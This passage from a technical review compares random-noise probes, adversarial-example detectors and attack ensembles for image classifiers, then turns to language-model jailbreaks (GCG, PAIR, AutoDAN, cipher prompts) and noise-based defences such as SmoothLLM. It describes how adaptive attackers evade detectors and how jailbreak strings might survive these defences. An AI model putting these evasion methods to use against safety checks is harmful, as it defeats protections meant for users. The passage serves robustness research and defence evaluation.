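All the attacks in these experiments targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. Drenkow and colleagues present their white-box setting as an approximate lower bound on detection, because an attacker with less access should not do better. This reasoning holds for access to the classifier, but an attacker who also knows about the projections can try to defeat them. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might spread the change more evenly over the network's features, and leave the question to future work.

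### Moving deeper into the wrong class

An attacker who knows about a noise test can push images farther past the decision boundary, and the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value leaves ample room to do so on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. If clean images lie about 0.2 from the boundary in l2 distance, moving them 0.2 past it takes a total l2 change of about 0.4, and the limit allows up to 1.74.

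If the boundary is flat, an attacked image 0.2 past it changes class under noise as often as a clean image 0.2 in front of it. Stronger noise doesn't help the defender, because it raises both rates equally. A test of label stability can therefore catch only attacked images that lie closer to the boundary than clean images do.

An attack that pushes an image too far into the wrong class makes the classifier overconfident, which the log-odds test and the step counts can both detect. The attack therefore has to stop at a depth that is normal for clean images. Tramèr and colleagues note that in logistic regression (a linear classifier), confidence, distance to the boundary and stability under noise are directly related, so matching one matches the others. This need not hold in a neural network, and Yu and colleagues hoped that attackers could not match all three at once.

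Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from clean images, which leaves an attacker less room to push an image past it. Tramèr and colleagues expect their attack on the log-odds test to be less effective on adversarially trained networks, but they leave open how well the test would work on these networks.

### How adaptive attackers fared

Huang and colleagues tried four adaptive attacks on their own detector.

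The detection rate on CIFAR-10 held for perturbations up to an l2 length of about 0.1, as their calculation predicted, and then fell in proportion to the length. A defender can raise σ to compensate, but this lowers accuracy on clean images.

They adjusted the CW attack to raise the classifier's average confidence in the wrong class from 0.73 to 0.97. The detector, trained on the iterated gradient-sign attack, caught 83.7% of these examples, down from 95%.

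The attacker computed each gradient as an average over many noisy copies of the image, which should produce examples that remain misclassified under noise. The paper reports that this made detection easier, but the detection rate rose in only one of four comparisons. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 91.2% to 96.7% for the iterated gradient-sign attack and fell from 99.8% to 94.4% for DeepFool. On MNIST, it fell in one case and stayed at 100% in the other. The gradient-sign attack on CIFAR-10 could change each pixel value by only 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual limit, so it had little room to move deeper into the wrong class's region.

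One attack added a penalty for being detected, based on the detector's score, and estimated its gradient by changing one pixel at a time. The detector draws new noise on every run, so its score for the same image varied, and this variation hid the effect of changing a pixel. Detection remained at 95.6%. The test used only MNIST because the estimates took so much computation. The result shows that this way of estimating the gradient failed, but an attacker can avoid using the detector's gradient altogether.

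Hosseini and colleagues attacked the log-odds test. They computed the average scores of clean images in each class, with and without noise, then used PGD to change an image until its own scores matched both averages for a wrong class. They call this logit mimicry (logits are raw scores). The attacker needs to know what the detector measures but doesn't need its gradient.

They ran this attack on a CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network trained on the scores of clean and attacked images with and without noise. The table gives the detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

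| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| CW objective | 99.9% | 100% |
| CW objective averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Both detectors rejected mimicry examples less often than clean images. Hosseini and colleagues then trained a detector on mimicry examples, and it caught 62.7% of new ones. When the attack also took this detector's score into account, the rate fell to 1.7%. Even after 25 rounds of attack and retraining, a detector caught 83.1% of mimicry examples but only 2.9% of examples tailored to it.

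The detector based on drops in confidence also uses a classifier trained on responses to noise, so mimicry may well work against it. Neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues tested it.

Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, although the designers of nearly all of them had already tried an adaptive attack. The 13 included the log-odds test and the combination of stability and closeness. To attack the log-odds test, they picked one clean image from another class and changed the attacked image until its raw scores matched those of the clean image. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the attacked images. A version of the test with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to keep the same false-alarm rate. When the attack also matched the scores on noisy copies, the detector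 caught none.

In their own adaptive test, Roth and colleagues averaged gradients over 100 noisy copies, and their detector still caught 71.4% of the attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over noise, but they changed the objective. Raising the wrong class's score under noise makes the prediction too stable and the classifier overconfident, so they copied a clean image's scores instead, which avoids both problems.

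To evade the detector of Yu and colleagues, they made a high-confidence adversarial example and ran a binary search along the straight line between it and the clean image. Points near the adversarial example are stable under noise but too deep in the wrong class, and points near the boundary are unstable. The search often finds a point in between that passes both tests. If it doesn't, the attacker starts again with a new example.

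This attack brought accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections. The original adaptive attack had combined four terms in one objective, which is hard to optimise, so its failure was weak evidence that the two tests conflict. The detector also used an unusual version of PGD that doesn't take the gradient's sign, so its step sizes varied enormously and the number of steps was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the standard version.

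The next table gives the detection rates before and after, with false-alarm rates in brackets.

| Detector | Attack that ignores it | Designers' adaptive attack | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, CIFAR-10 | 99.1% (0.2%) | 71.4% (4.5%) | 0% |
| Stability and closeness, ImageNet | 89.6% (5%) | 49.0% (20%) | 0% |

The same reasoning applies to random projections. If an attacker makes an image's internal activations match those of a clean image from another class, both images get the same vote from every random projection the defender draws. Tramèr and colleagues found that matching activations gets past many detectors. How well the defense still detects attacks would depend on how closely an attacker can match the activations within a given perturbation limit.

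### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies a noise-based detector to medical scans. The detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 and flags the scan if the prediction shifts by more than two standard deviations of the shift on clean scans, so setting the threshold requires only clean data. Across chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks, it caught 94.8% of attacked images on average, with 3.0% false alarms. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for one-step attacks on retinal photographs. The four attacks target the classifier, so the average is comparable only to the first column of the table above.

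*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that PGD examples were more stable than clean images under small random changes of 1/255 or 4/255 per value. The PGD examples became unstable only under larger changes. The paper calls this "false stability" and treats unusual stability as a sign of attack. A test that looks for instability under weak noise would miss these attacked images.

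Later papers dispute how useful this sign is. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that the sign separates clean from attacked images poorly, especially when the classes are very similar. The paper compares how far an image's internal representation moves under noise of 4/255 and of 32/255, since attacked images move much more under strong noise. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) also finds that clean and attacked images separate at high noise levels, and uses this to decide when to switch on a defence that modifies the image.

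*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* sets its threshold using only clean images and the noise strength, so the calibration is attack-agnostic. But the decision to treat stability as suspicious came from studying PGD examples, so the method still relies on an assumption about the attack. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary might instead produce images that are unusually unstable under noise.

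One response is to use more measures of instability. *AEGIS* (2026) criticises most detectors based on random image changes for using only a few, such as the variance of the predictions or how often the label changes. However, adding measurements may not make a detector harder to evade, since the log-odds test was easier to evade with ten kinds of noise than with one.

Some recent detectors have been tested against attacks that also target the detector. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical detector that compares a set of incoming images with a set of clean ones. In its adaptive test, the attacker has full access to the classifier and the detector, and changes all the images together to raise the classifier's error while lowering the detector's statistic. This objective suits the detector because an attacker who optimised each image separately could not control the statistic for the whole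 set.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports success in detecting attacks on a robot system that predicts future video frames before acting. The attacks aim to corrupt those predictions. The detector adds a little noise to the predicted frames and measures how strongly the system's own model corrects them. Its AUC was 0.89 for the weakest attack and 1.00 for two stronger ones. When the attacker also tried to lower the detector's score, the corruption fell from 0.279 to 0.064. The paper concludes that an attacker can't both evade the detector and do much damage.

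The conflict may be real in that setting, because corrupted video differs from normal video by definition. A classifier is an easier target, since every wrong class contains clean images whose scores the attacker can copy. But Yu and colleagues also inferred a conflict when one combined objective failed, and a simpler attack later passed both of their tests. The robot result would be stronger if it also held against attacks built in other ways.

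*Learning to Verify* recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the perturbations stay within their limits, and reporting how often the attacks succeed, so that readers don't mistake a weak attack for evidence of a strong detector. It also notes that detecting adversarial examples can be as hard as classifying them correctly when the attacker is fully informed.

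## Random probes and attacks compared on cost and accuracy

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) measured the robustness of the same networks with random noise and with gradient attacks. The noise test drew up to 700,000 random perturbations of a fixed size for each image and counted the image as a failure if any changed the prediction. On ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it found far fewer failures than gradient attacks of the same size. The counts were close only when the perturbations were large.

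If none of the 700,000 noise draws causes an image to be misclassified, its error rate under noise is below about four in a million, with 95% confidence. PGD with 20 steps takes only 40 forward and backward passes in total, and it made the ImageNet network misclassify practically every image with changes of up to 4/255.

### Noise that leans towards the attack

Rossolini also tested noise that lies between the two extremes. Let v be the direction of an attack's perturbation, scaled to length 1, and r the perturbation's size. The tester draws Gaussian noise z with a standard deviation of 1 for each input value, shifts it by κ in the direction v, and rescales the result to size r:

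$$\eta = r\,\frac{\kappa v + z}{\|\kappa v + z\|}.$$

With κ = 0, the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. As κ grows, the draws concentrate around v until they are almost identical to the attack. The share of draws that the network misclassifies shows whether the attack found a wide region of errors or an isolated point. Rossolini estimated this share from 256 draws for each of 2,000 ImageNet images.

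The reference value for κ is the fourth root of d, about 19.7 for ImageNet and 7.4 for CIFAR-10. The random part z has a length of about √d, or 388 for ImageNet, so it is much longer than the shift. For l2 perturbations, the fraction of the noise's length that points along v is

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{d+\kappa^2}},$$

which is about 5% for ImageNet and 13% for CIFAR-10 at the reference value. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255. The noise-aware attack is Rossolini's own. At each step it averages the gradient over ten noisy copies drawn around its current direction, so it looks for wide regions of errors.

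| Attack | Images fooled by the attack | Errors under noise at the reference κ | κ at which a quarter of the noise causes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |
| FGSM (one step) | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |

The strongest attack on the list leaves the fewest errors in its neighbourhood, and FGSM, which researchers usually dismiss as weak, leaves the second fewest. Attack success is therefore a poor predictor of how often nearby noise causes errors.

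Part of the gap comes from how the test defines size. For l-infinity perturbations, the test scales the noise so that its largest change equals 4/255. The largest of 150,528 Gaussian draws is about 4.6 times the standard deviation, so a typical value changes by less than 1/255, whereas FGSM changes nearly every value by the full 4/255. But the gap is also wide for l2 perturbations, where the noise and the attack have the same length. At size 1.0, the noise-aware attack fooled 95.7% of images, and noise around it caused errors 12.8% of the time.

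Even the 10.6% overstates the risk from ordinary noise. Along any fixed direction, uniform noise behaves like a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 on the scale of κ. A shift of 19.7 is therefore 19.7 standard deviations, which uniform noise would reach less than once in 10⁸⁰ draws. Rossolini presents the reference value as a convenient point and defends it by comparing how images rank. Images that fail often at small κ also tend to fail often under uniform noise. This agreement is still fairly strong at the reference value but weakens quickly beyond it. The agreement supports using the score to find the more fragile images, but not to predict how often they fail.

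The score depends on the attack as well as the network. With l2 perturbations of size 1.0, noise at the reference κ moves an image about 0.05 along v. If the boundary is flat and v points straight at it, the 12.8% score means about one image in eight lies within 0.05 of an error. Noise around PGD's directions gave only 5.3% for the same network, so PGD's directions probably point less directly at the nearest boundary.

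An attack's success rate is a poor guide to everyday risk. PGD with 20 steps fooled at least 99.7% of images on all four ImageNet networks that Rossolini tested, so its success rate did not distinguish them. Under noise around the noise-aware attack, their error rates differed: 14.8% for VGG-16, 10.6% for ResNet-50, 7.2% for WideResNet-101 and 4.5% for the transformer ViT-B. At κ = 5, the images most at risk were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence. Confidence may therefore help flag images that the network could misclassify under ordinary noise, although it is unreliable against an attacker.

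For security, the noise test is the poor guide, because an attacker looks for exactly the rare errors that 700,000 random trials miss.

### Fixed ensembles of attacks

Researchers therefore judge defences mainly by attacks, but a single attack can miss errors too. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) showed this with random sampling in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions where it is linear, so a solver can find the shortest adversarial perturbation within any one region. Because there are far too many regions to check, the attack samples random points around the best adversarial example so far, solves the problem in each point's region, and repeats this for 400 or 500 regions. It usually matched or beat the best of PGD, DeepFool and the CW attack. On networks trained against l-infinity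 perturbations, the three older attacks sometimes overestimated l2 robustness by a wide margin.

The usual remedy is to run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives them all. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack this way, with fixed settings so that the result does not depend on the tester's tuning. It has four parts:

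1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step of twice the permitted perturbation, halves the step when progress slows, and continues from the best point so far. It maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, for 100 steps.
2. The same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
3. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also aimed at nine classes.
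4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The second part guards against gradients that round to zero because a network is extremely confident, for instance after its designer has multiplied all its scores by a large constant. Croce and Hein's loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

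Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent defence papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the defence's designers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had run PGD 180 times per image with 200 steps each time. The table gives the accuracy of five of the networks under each attack.

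| Network | Clean | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast one-step training by Wong and colleagues | 83.34% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 46.06% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| CIFAR-10, third network | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
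| CIFAR-10, fourth network | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| MNIST | 98.86% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 64.25% |

Any one attack can fail badly. The cross-entropy attack has little effect on the third network, which the next two attacks defeat completely. FAB has no effect on the fourth network, where random search does better than every gradient attack. Across all 49 networks, the largest gap to the best attack was 89 points for the cross-entropy version, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for the version with the new loss. Different attacks also succeed on different images, which is why all four together reduce accuracy on the fourth network to 18.50%, while the best single attack reduces it to 20.44%.

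Defences that use randomness need a variant of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 runs and drops FAB, because FAB's examples lie so close to the boundary that a small change in the network undoes them. In seven of nine tests of such defences, this variant brought accuracy more than 10 points below the reported figure.

AutoAttack stops testing an image once an attack on it succeeds, so it takes less computation on weak models. Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 183 passes per image on one network with no robustness, compared with the maximum of 7,566.

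### What an ensemble still shares

An ensemble of attacks can make up for a weakness in one attack if another lacks it, but not for an assumption that they all share. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found such an assumption in AutoAttack. The defence they studied gives the network a real and a dummy output for each class. Training steers attacked images towards the dummy output of their correct class, which the system then converts back into the correct label.

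Each attack in AutoAttack is designed to make some other output score higher than the correct one. The dummy output is the easiest to raise, so the attacks keep pushing images into it, which doesn't reduce accuracy. AutoAttack left 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that lowers the real and dummy outputs together, giving more weight to whichever is currently higher. It reduced accuracy below AutoAttack's result within three steps and left 32.01% after 100. A version with 1,000 steps left 29.52%. The attack had to be adaptive because designing it required knowing how the defence pairs its outputs.

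The public leaderboard RobustBench partly allows for such cases by listing the best known accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure for each of more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence.

A faulty implementation can weaken an attack as much as a poor objective can. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that ran 102 attack implementations on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Each attack got the same budget of forward and backward passes, and the benchmark kept the best perturbation found at any step. It then scored each attack's optimality by comparing its curve of accuracy against perturbation size with a curve built from the best results of all the attacks. On CIFAR-10,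 AutoAttack's PGD variant scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the choice of loss and the number of restarts. A paper that names only the attack therefore omits details readers need to interpret its result.

### Attacks that return a distance

AutoAttack tests one perturbation size at a time. Smallest-perturbation attacks instead return a distance for each image, which many random probes also try to estimate. A tester can use these distances to plot the model's accuracy at every perturbation size.

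Scionis and colleagues combined several of these attacks into ensembles with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They divided each budget greedily, repeatedly giving more passes to the attack that improved the result most per added pass. They tuned the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. Over the whole l2 curve, the 4,000-pass ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks. For one ImageNet network with l2 changes of up to 3, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-pass ensemble.

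At the standard l-infinity perturbation size, the setting AutoAttack was built for, it beat the 12,000-pass ensemble on 8 of the 13 networks, though the average difference was only 0.2 points.

More passes can only shorten the distances an attack has found, so the accuracy curve can only fall. A tester can therefore reject a weak defence early. Scionis and colleagues show a defence whose curve after 4,000 passes already lies below a rival's after 12,000. An estimate based on noise can move either way as samples are added.

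Both benchmarks score each attack against the best result in the benchmark's own pool, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that the attack found the true adversarial distance. Scionis and colleagues include only gradient attacks in their pool, and they warn that it will misjudge defences that mask gradients or include operations without usable gradients. Counting errors under noise is a useful check on such defences.

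Robustness scores that don't require running attacks are often promoted for their speed. Talluri describes one from 2025, RDI, which measures how well a network's internal features separate the classes and runs about 30 times faster than PGD.

### The same distance from labels alone

An attack and a noise probe can be compared directly if both estimate the same distance for the same purpose. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison in a study of privacy, where the goal is to find out whether a given image was in a model's training set. Models tend to keep their predictions over a larger neighbourhood around training images, so the method guesses "member" if the distance to the decision boundary exceeds a threshold. The attacker sees only predicted labels and can estimate the distance in two ways.

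The first is HopSkipJump, a boundary attack. It starts from a random misclassified point, which may be far from the image, and moves along the decision boundary while reducing the distance to the image. The second counts errors under Gaussian noise and uses the count in place of the distance. For comparison, the researchers also ran the CW attack with full access to the model.

The target was a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 images. The results depended on the query budget:

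| Queries per image | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | Noise gave the most accurate guesses of the label-only methods |
| About 2,500 | The boundary attack matched the CW attack, which used about 2,000 queries |
| Larger budgets | The boundary attack stayed ahead of noise |

Noise probably does well with few queries because every noisy copy is informative, whereas the boundary attack uses its first queries to approach the image. More noisy copies reduce the sampling error but not the error from curvature, and they cannot distinguish between two images that both keep their label on every copy. With more queries, the boundary attack continues to find adversarial examples closer to the image. At a commercial service's prices, 2,500 queries cost about $0.25 per image.

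These figures measure how well each method predicts membership. A crude distance is enough for that if it ranks training images above others, so the crossover might come earlier or later for a tester who needs the distance itself. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested noise on four tables of personal or location data, using 10,000 queries per record. On shopping records, its membership predictions were correct 87.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for an attack that uses the model's confidence scores. On census records, its accuracy was 58.7%, no better than assuming that every misclassified record was absent from the training set.

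The MemGuard defence alters confidence scores but not labels. It reduced the score-based attack to chance (50%) on all four datasets and had no effect on the noise method. Counting labels might also avoid the problem that dummy classes cause for AutoAttack, because a label-only tester does not receive the dummy outputs.

### Costs and errors side by side

The table lists the random probes for images, followed by three attacks for comparison. The costs are for one input at typical published settings, and vary with the noise strength and the precision required. The last column describes how a defence designer or attacker can make the result misleading for probes that measure a model, and how the detectors fared against attackers who knew about them.

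| Method | Access needed | Cost per input | What it estimates | Main error | Exposure to an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in a random 48-dimensional subspace | Scores | 2,450 queries | Adversarial distance | About 10% scatter on a flat boundary; too high if the search is weak | Masking can inflate the distance |
| Counting errors under noise | Labels | 1,000 to 10,000 queries | Noise error rate, or distance on a flat boundary | Misses narrow error regions | Attacker can aim for errors that noise misses |
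| Multilevel splitting | Scores | About 60 million queries for a rate of 2.9 in ten million | Noise error rate | May give zero for an isolated pocket of errors | Attacker can aim for errors that noise misses |
| Flat-boundary formula | Gradients | 9 gradient evaluations for ten classes | Noise error rate | Ignores curvature | Masking distorts the rate |
| Noise around an attack's direction | Gradients for the attack, then labels | 256 queries plus the attack | Share of errors near one adversarial example | Changes with the attack | A masked gradient gives a useless direction |
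| CLEVER | Gradients | 512,000 gradient evaluations per wrong class | Lower limit on adversarial distance | Too high for at least 14% to 54% of images in one CIFAR-10 study | Masking inflates the score |
| GREAT Score | Scores | 1 query for each of 500 generated pictures | Ranking of models | Not a valid distance | Higher confidence raises the score |
| Randomized smoothing | Labels | 100,100 queries | Certified radius of the smoothed classifier | Often far too small; at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong | Holds within the radius |
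| Detector: drops in confidence | Scores | 51 queries | Whether the input was attacked | Missed about 23% of CW examples on CIFAR-10 at 5% false alarms | Designers' attack cut detection from 95% to 83.7%; score mimicry untested |
| Detector: log-odds under noise | Scores | 1 query, plus 1 per noisy copy | Whether the input was attacked | Missed 0.9% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 | Detection fell to 0% |
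| Detector: stability and closeness | Gradients | About 5 seconds on ImageNet | Whether the input was attacked | Missed 2.4% of PGD examples at 5% false alarms | Detection fell to 0% |
| Detector: random projections | Internal activations | 1 query | Whether the input was attacked | AUC of 0.92 to 0.98 on small images, 0.74 to 0.79 on mini-ImageNet for gradient attacks | Untested |
| Label-only boundary attack | Labels | About 2,500 queries | Upper limit on adversarial distance | Too high if the search stalls | Tester can spend more queries |
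| AutoAttack | Gradients and scores | Up to 7,566 passes | Upper limit on robust accuracy at one size | Too high if all four attacks share a blind spot | Dummy classes nearly doubled the accuracy it measured |
| Smallest-perturbation ensemble | Gradients | 4,000 to 12,000 passes | Upper limit on adversarial distance | Too high if every attack in the pool fails | Masking can inflate the distance |

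## Random perturbation of prompts to language models

Image probes add small numbers to pixel values, but a prompt to a language model is a string of characters, so the smallest possible change is one character. The effect of a change depends on where it falls. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while deleting "a" barely affects it. Researchers often measure a text perturbation by its Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ.

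Failure also means something different for a language model than for a classifier, because a prompt has no single correct label. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets an unsafe answer instead of a refusal. A separate program, the judge, labels each answer 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it gets an unsafe answer, so the rate depends on the judge as well as the model.

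### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence based on the finding that random character changes can disable GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a nonsensical string and appends it to a harmful request. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama2, two open models from 2023. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in the appended strings reduced the success rate to below 1% for some types of noise, though the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which types. A harmful request with a few typing errors is still readable, so once the string stops working, the model usually refuses.

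SmoothLLM handles each prompt as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly perturb q% of the characters in each. One version inserts new characters, another replaces characters at scattered positions, and a third replaces a consecutive block.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Label each answer with the judge.
4. Set the vote V to 1 if the share of unsafe answers exceeds a threshold γ, normally one half, and to 0 otherwise.
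5. Return a randomly chosen answer whose label matches V.

With Q₁ to Q_N for the noisy copies and J for the judge's label, the vote is

$$V = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)\big) > \gamma\right].$$

The noise covers the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it contains an attack string or where the string begins.

With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both answers are unsafe. In this setting, replacing 10% of the characters at scattered positions cut GCG's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM also halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent text until it works.

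The defence takes N model calls per prompt, typically no more than 20, plus the computation for the judge. Robey and colleagues compare this with the roughly 256,000 queries that GCG uses to produce one string, and describe the difference as five to six orders of magnitude. With ten copies the ratio is about 26,000, which is closer to four. The defender also has to make these calls for every prompt, including the harmless ones that make up most of the traffic, while the attacker runs GCG only once per string.

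Noise also worsens answers to harmless prompts. With 5% noise and 20 copies, Llama2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by answering the original prompt whenever at least one noisy copy got a safe answer. Taken literally, that rule would give an attacker the unsafe answer whenever the noise disrupted the attack, so the robustness they report for it probably depends on a step they don't describe.

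With few copies and 20% noise, the measured success rate was higher than with weaker noise because the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges count that reply as unsafe.

### What the fragility assumption guarantees

Robey and colleagues also calculate how likely the defence is to work. They assume that an attack string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the string's characters change and succeeds otherwise. If a single noisy copy gets a safe answer with probability p, the vote is safe with probability

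$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, p^{t}(1-p)^{N-t}.$$

For example, suppose a prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string, and the attack fails once eight of those 95 change. Noise of 10% replaces 16 characters, an average of about nine of them in the string. About 78% of copies then get a safe answer, and a vote over ten copies is safe 99% of the time. Noise of 5% replaces only eight characters, and the attack fails only if all eight are in the string. Fewer than 1% of copies then get a safe answer, and the vote almost always fails. Voting therefore raises the chance of a safe answer if most copies are safe, but lowers it otherwise.

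Unlike the certified radius of a smoothed image classifier, SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only if the attack string is fragile, which the defender cannot check for unseen strings.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama2 and Vicuna by changing more and more characters of each attack. The success rate decayed but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama2 with k scattered replacements, it followed

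$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

so about 1.3% of attacks survive however many characters change. With a consecutive block the floor was 4.3%. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and to a higher floor, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain by its reliance on the meaning of the prompt instead of an exact sequence of characters.

They therefore assume only that a noisy copy gets an unsafe answer with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. On the curve above, six changes bring the attack's success rate below 5%. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, they find that ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of a safe vote against GCG on Llama2.

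This step treats an average over many attack strings as if it applied to each one. If every string has a 5% chance of surviving the noise on each copy, voting over ten copies almost always stops it. But the average is also 5% if one string in twenty survives every time and the rest never do. Voting cannot stop a string that always survives, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it. The fitted curve does not distinguish the two cases. It also comes from examples of a particular attack, so the guarantee is no longer attack-agnostic.

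### Which harmful prompts survive character noise

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested SmoothLLM as a detector on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2, Vicuna and Guanaco, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of characters replaced. The table gives the range of AUCs across these models, next to that of a perplexity check, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

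| Harmful prompts | SmoothLLM | Perplexity check |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: nonsense strings | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| PAIR: fluent rewrites (four models) | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| AutoDAN: fluent text from an automated search | 0.51 to 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Handwritten prompts that set instructions against safety training | 0.66 to 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Handwritten prompts in formats that safety training rarely covers | 0.67 to 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.69 |
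| Cipher: requests in code | 0.50 to 0.55 on five models, 0.91 on one | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Chen and colleagues assumed that SmoothLLM never flags a harmless prompt, so its AUCs are, if anything, too high. Under that assumption, the AUC of a yes-or-no test is (1 + detection rate)/2, so an AUC of 0.5 means that the test detects nothing. On the smaller Llama2, SmoothLLM detected 1% of the Cipher prompts.

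SmoothLLM's character noise worked best on nonsense strings, but the perplexity check did better on those strings for five of the six models and needs only one extra run. SmoothLLM is therefore most useful on fluent prompts, but its results on them vary widely. It caught 67% of AutoDAN prompts on the larger Llama2 and under 3% on the larger Vicuna. Cipher prompts include several worked examples of the code, so a few wrong characters probably leave enough of the pattern for the model to follow.

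The high scores on PAIR conflict with other evidence. On the larger Vicuna, Chen and colleagues report that SmoothLLM caught 92% of successful PAIR prompts. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, found that it cut PAIR's success rate on a model of that name and size only from 69% to 55%. The gap may be because PAIR keeps trying until a prompt works once. Some of those prompts may have succeeded by luck and would have failed on a second run even without noise. Any method that reruns the model would then look effective. Different judges could also explain part of the gap.

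SmoothLLM's ten extra runs took 1,568 seconds on Chen and colleagues' test, compared with 394 seconds for answering the prompts without a defence.

Another response to fluent attacks is to change the prompt's wording instead of its characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) still combines the answers to many altered copies of a prompt, but each alteration preserves the prompt's meaning. Across three models and three attacks, it reports a better balance between safety and ordinary performance than earlier defences.

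### Noise in the token embeddings

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A tester can add arbitrarily small noise to these numbers, just as with pixels.

Lin and colleagues use random perturbations to detect jailbreaks. They argue that attackers usually start from a request that the model refuses and revise it many times before it works. Successful prompts should therefore be surrounded by prompts that the model refuses, so a small perturbation should bring the refusal back, whereas a harmless prompt has no refusal nearby. Image detectors rely on a similar argument, that an attacked image lies just past the decision boundary.

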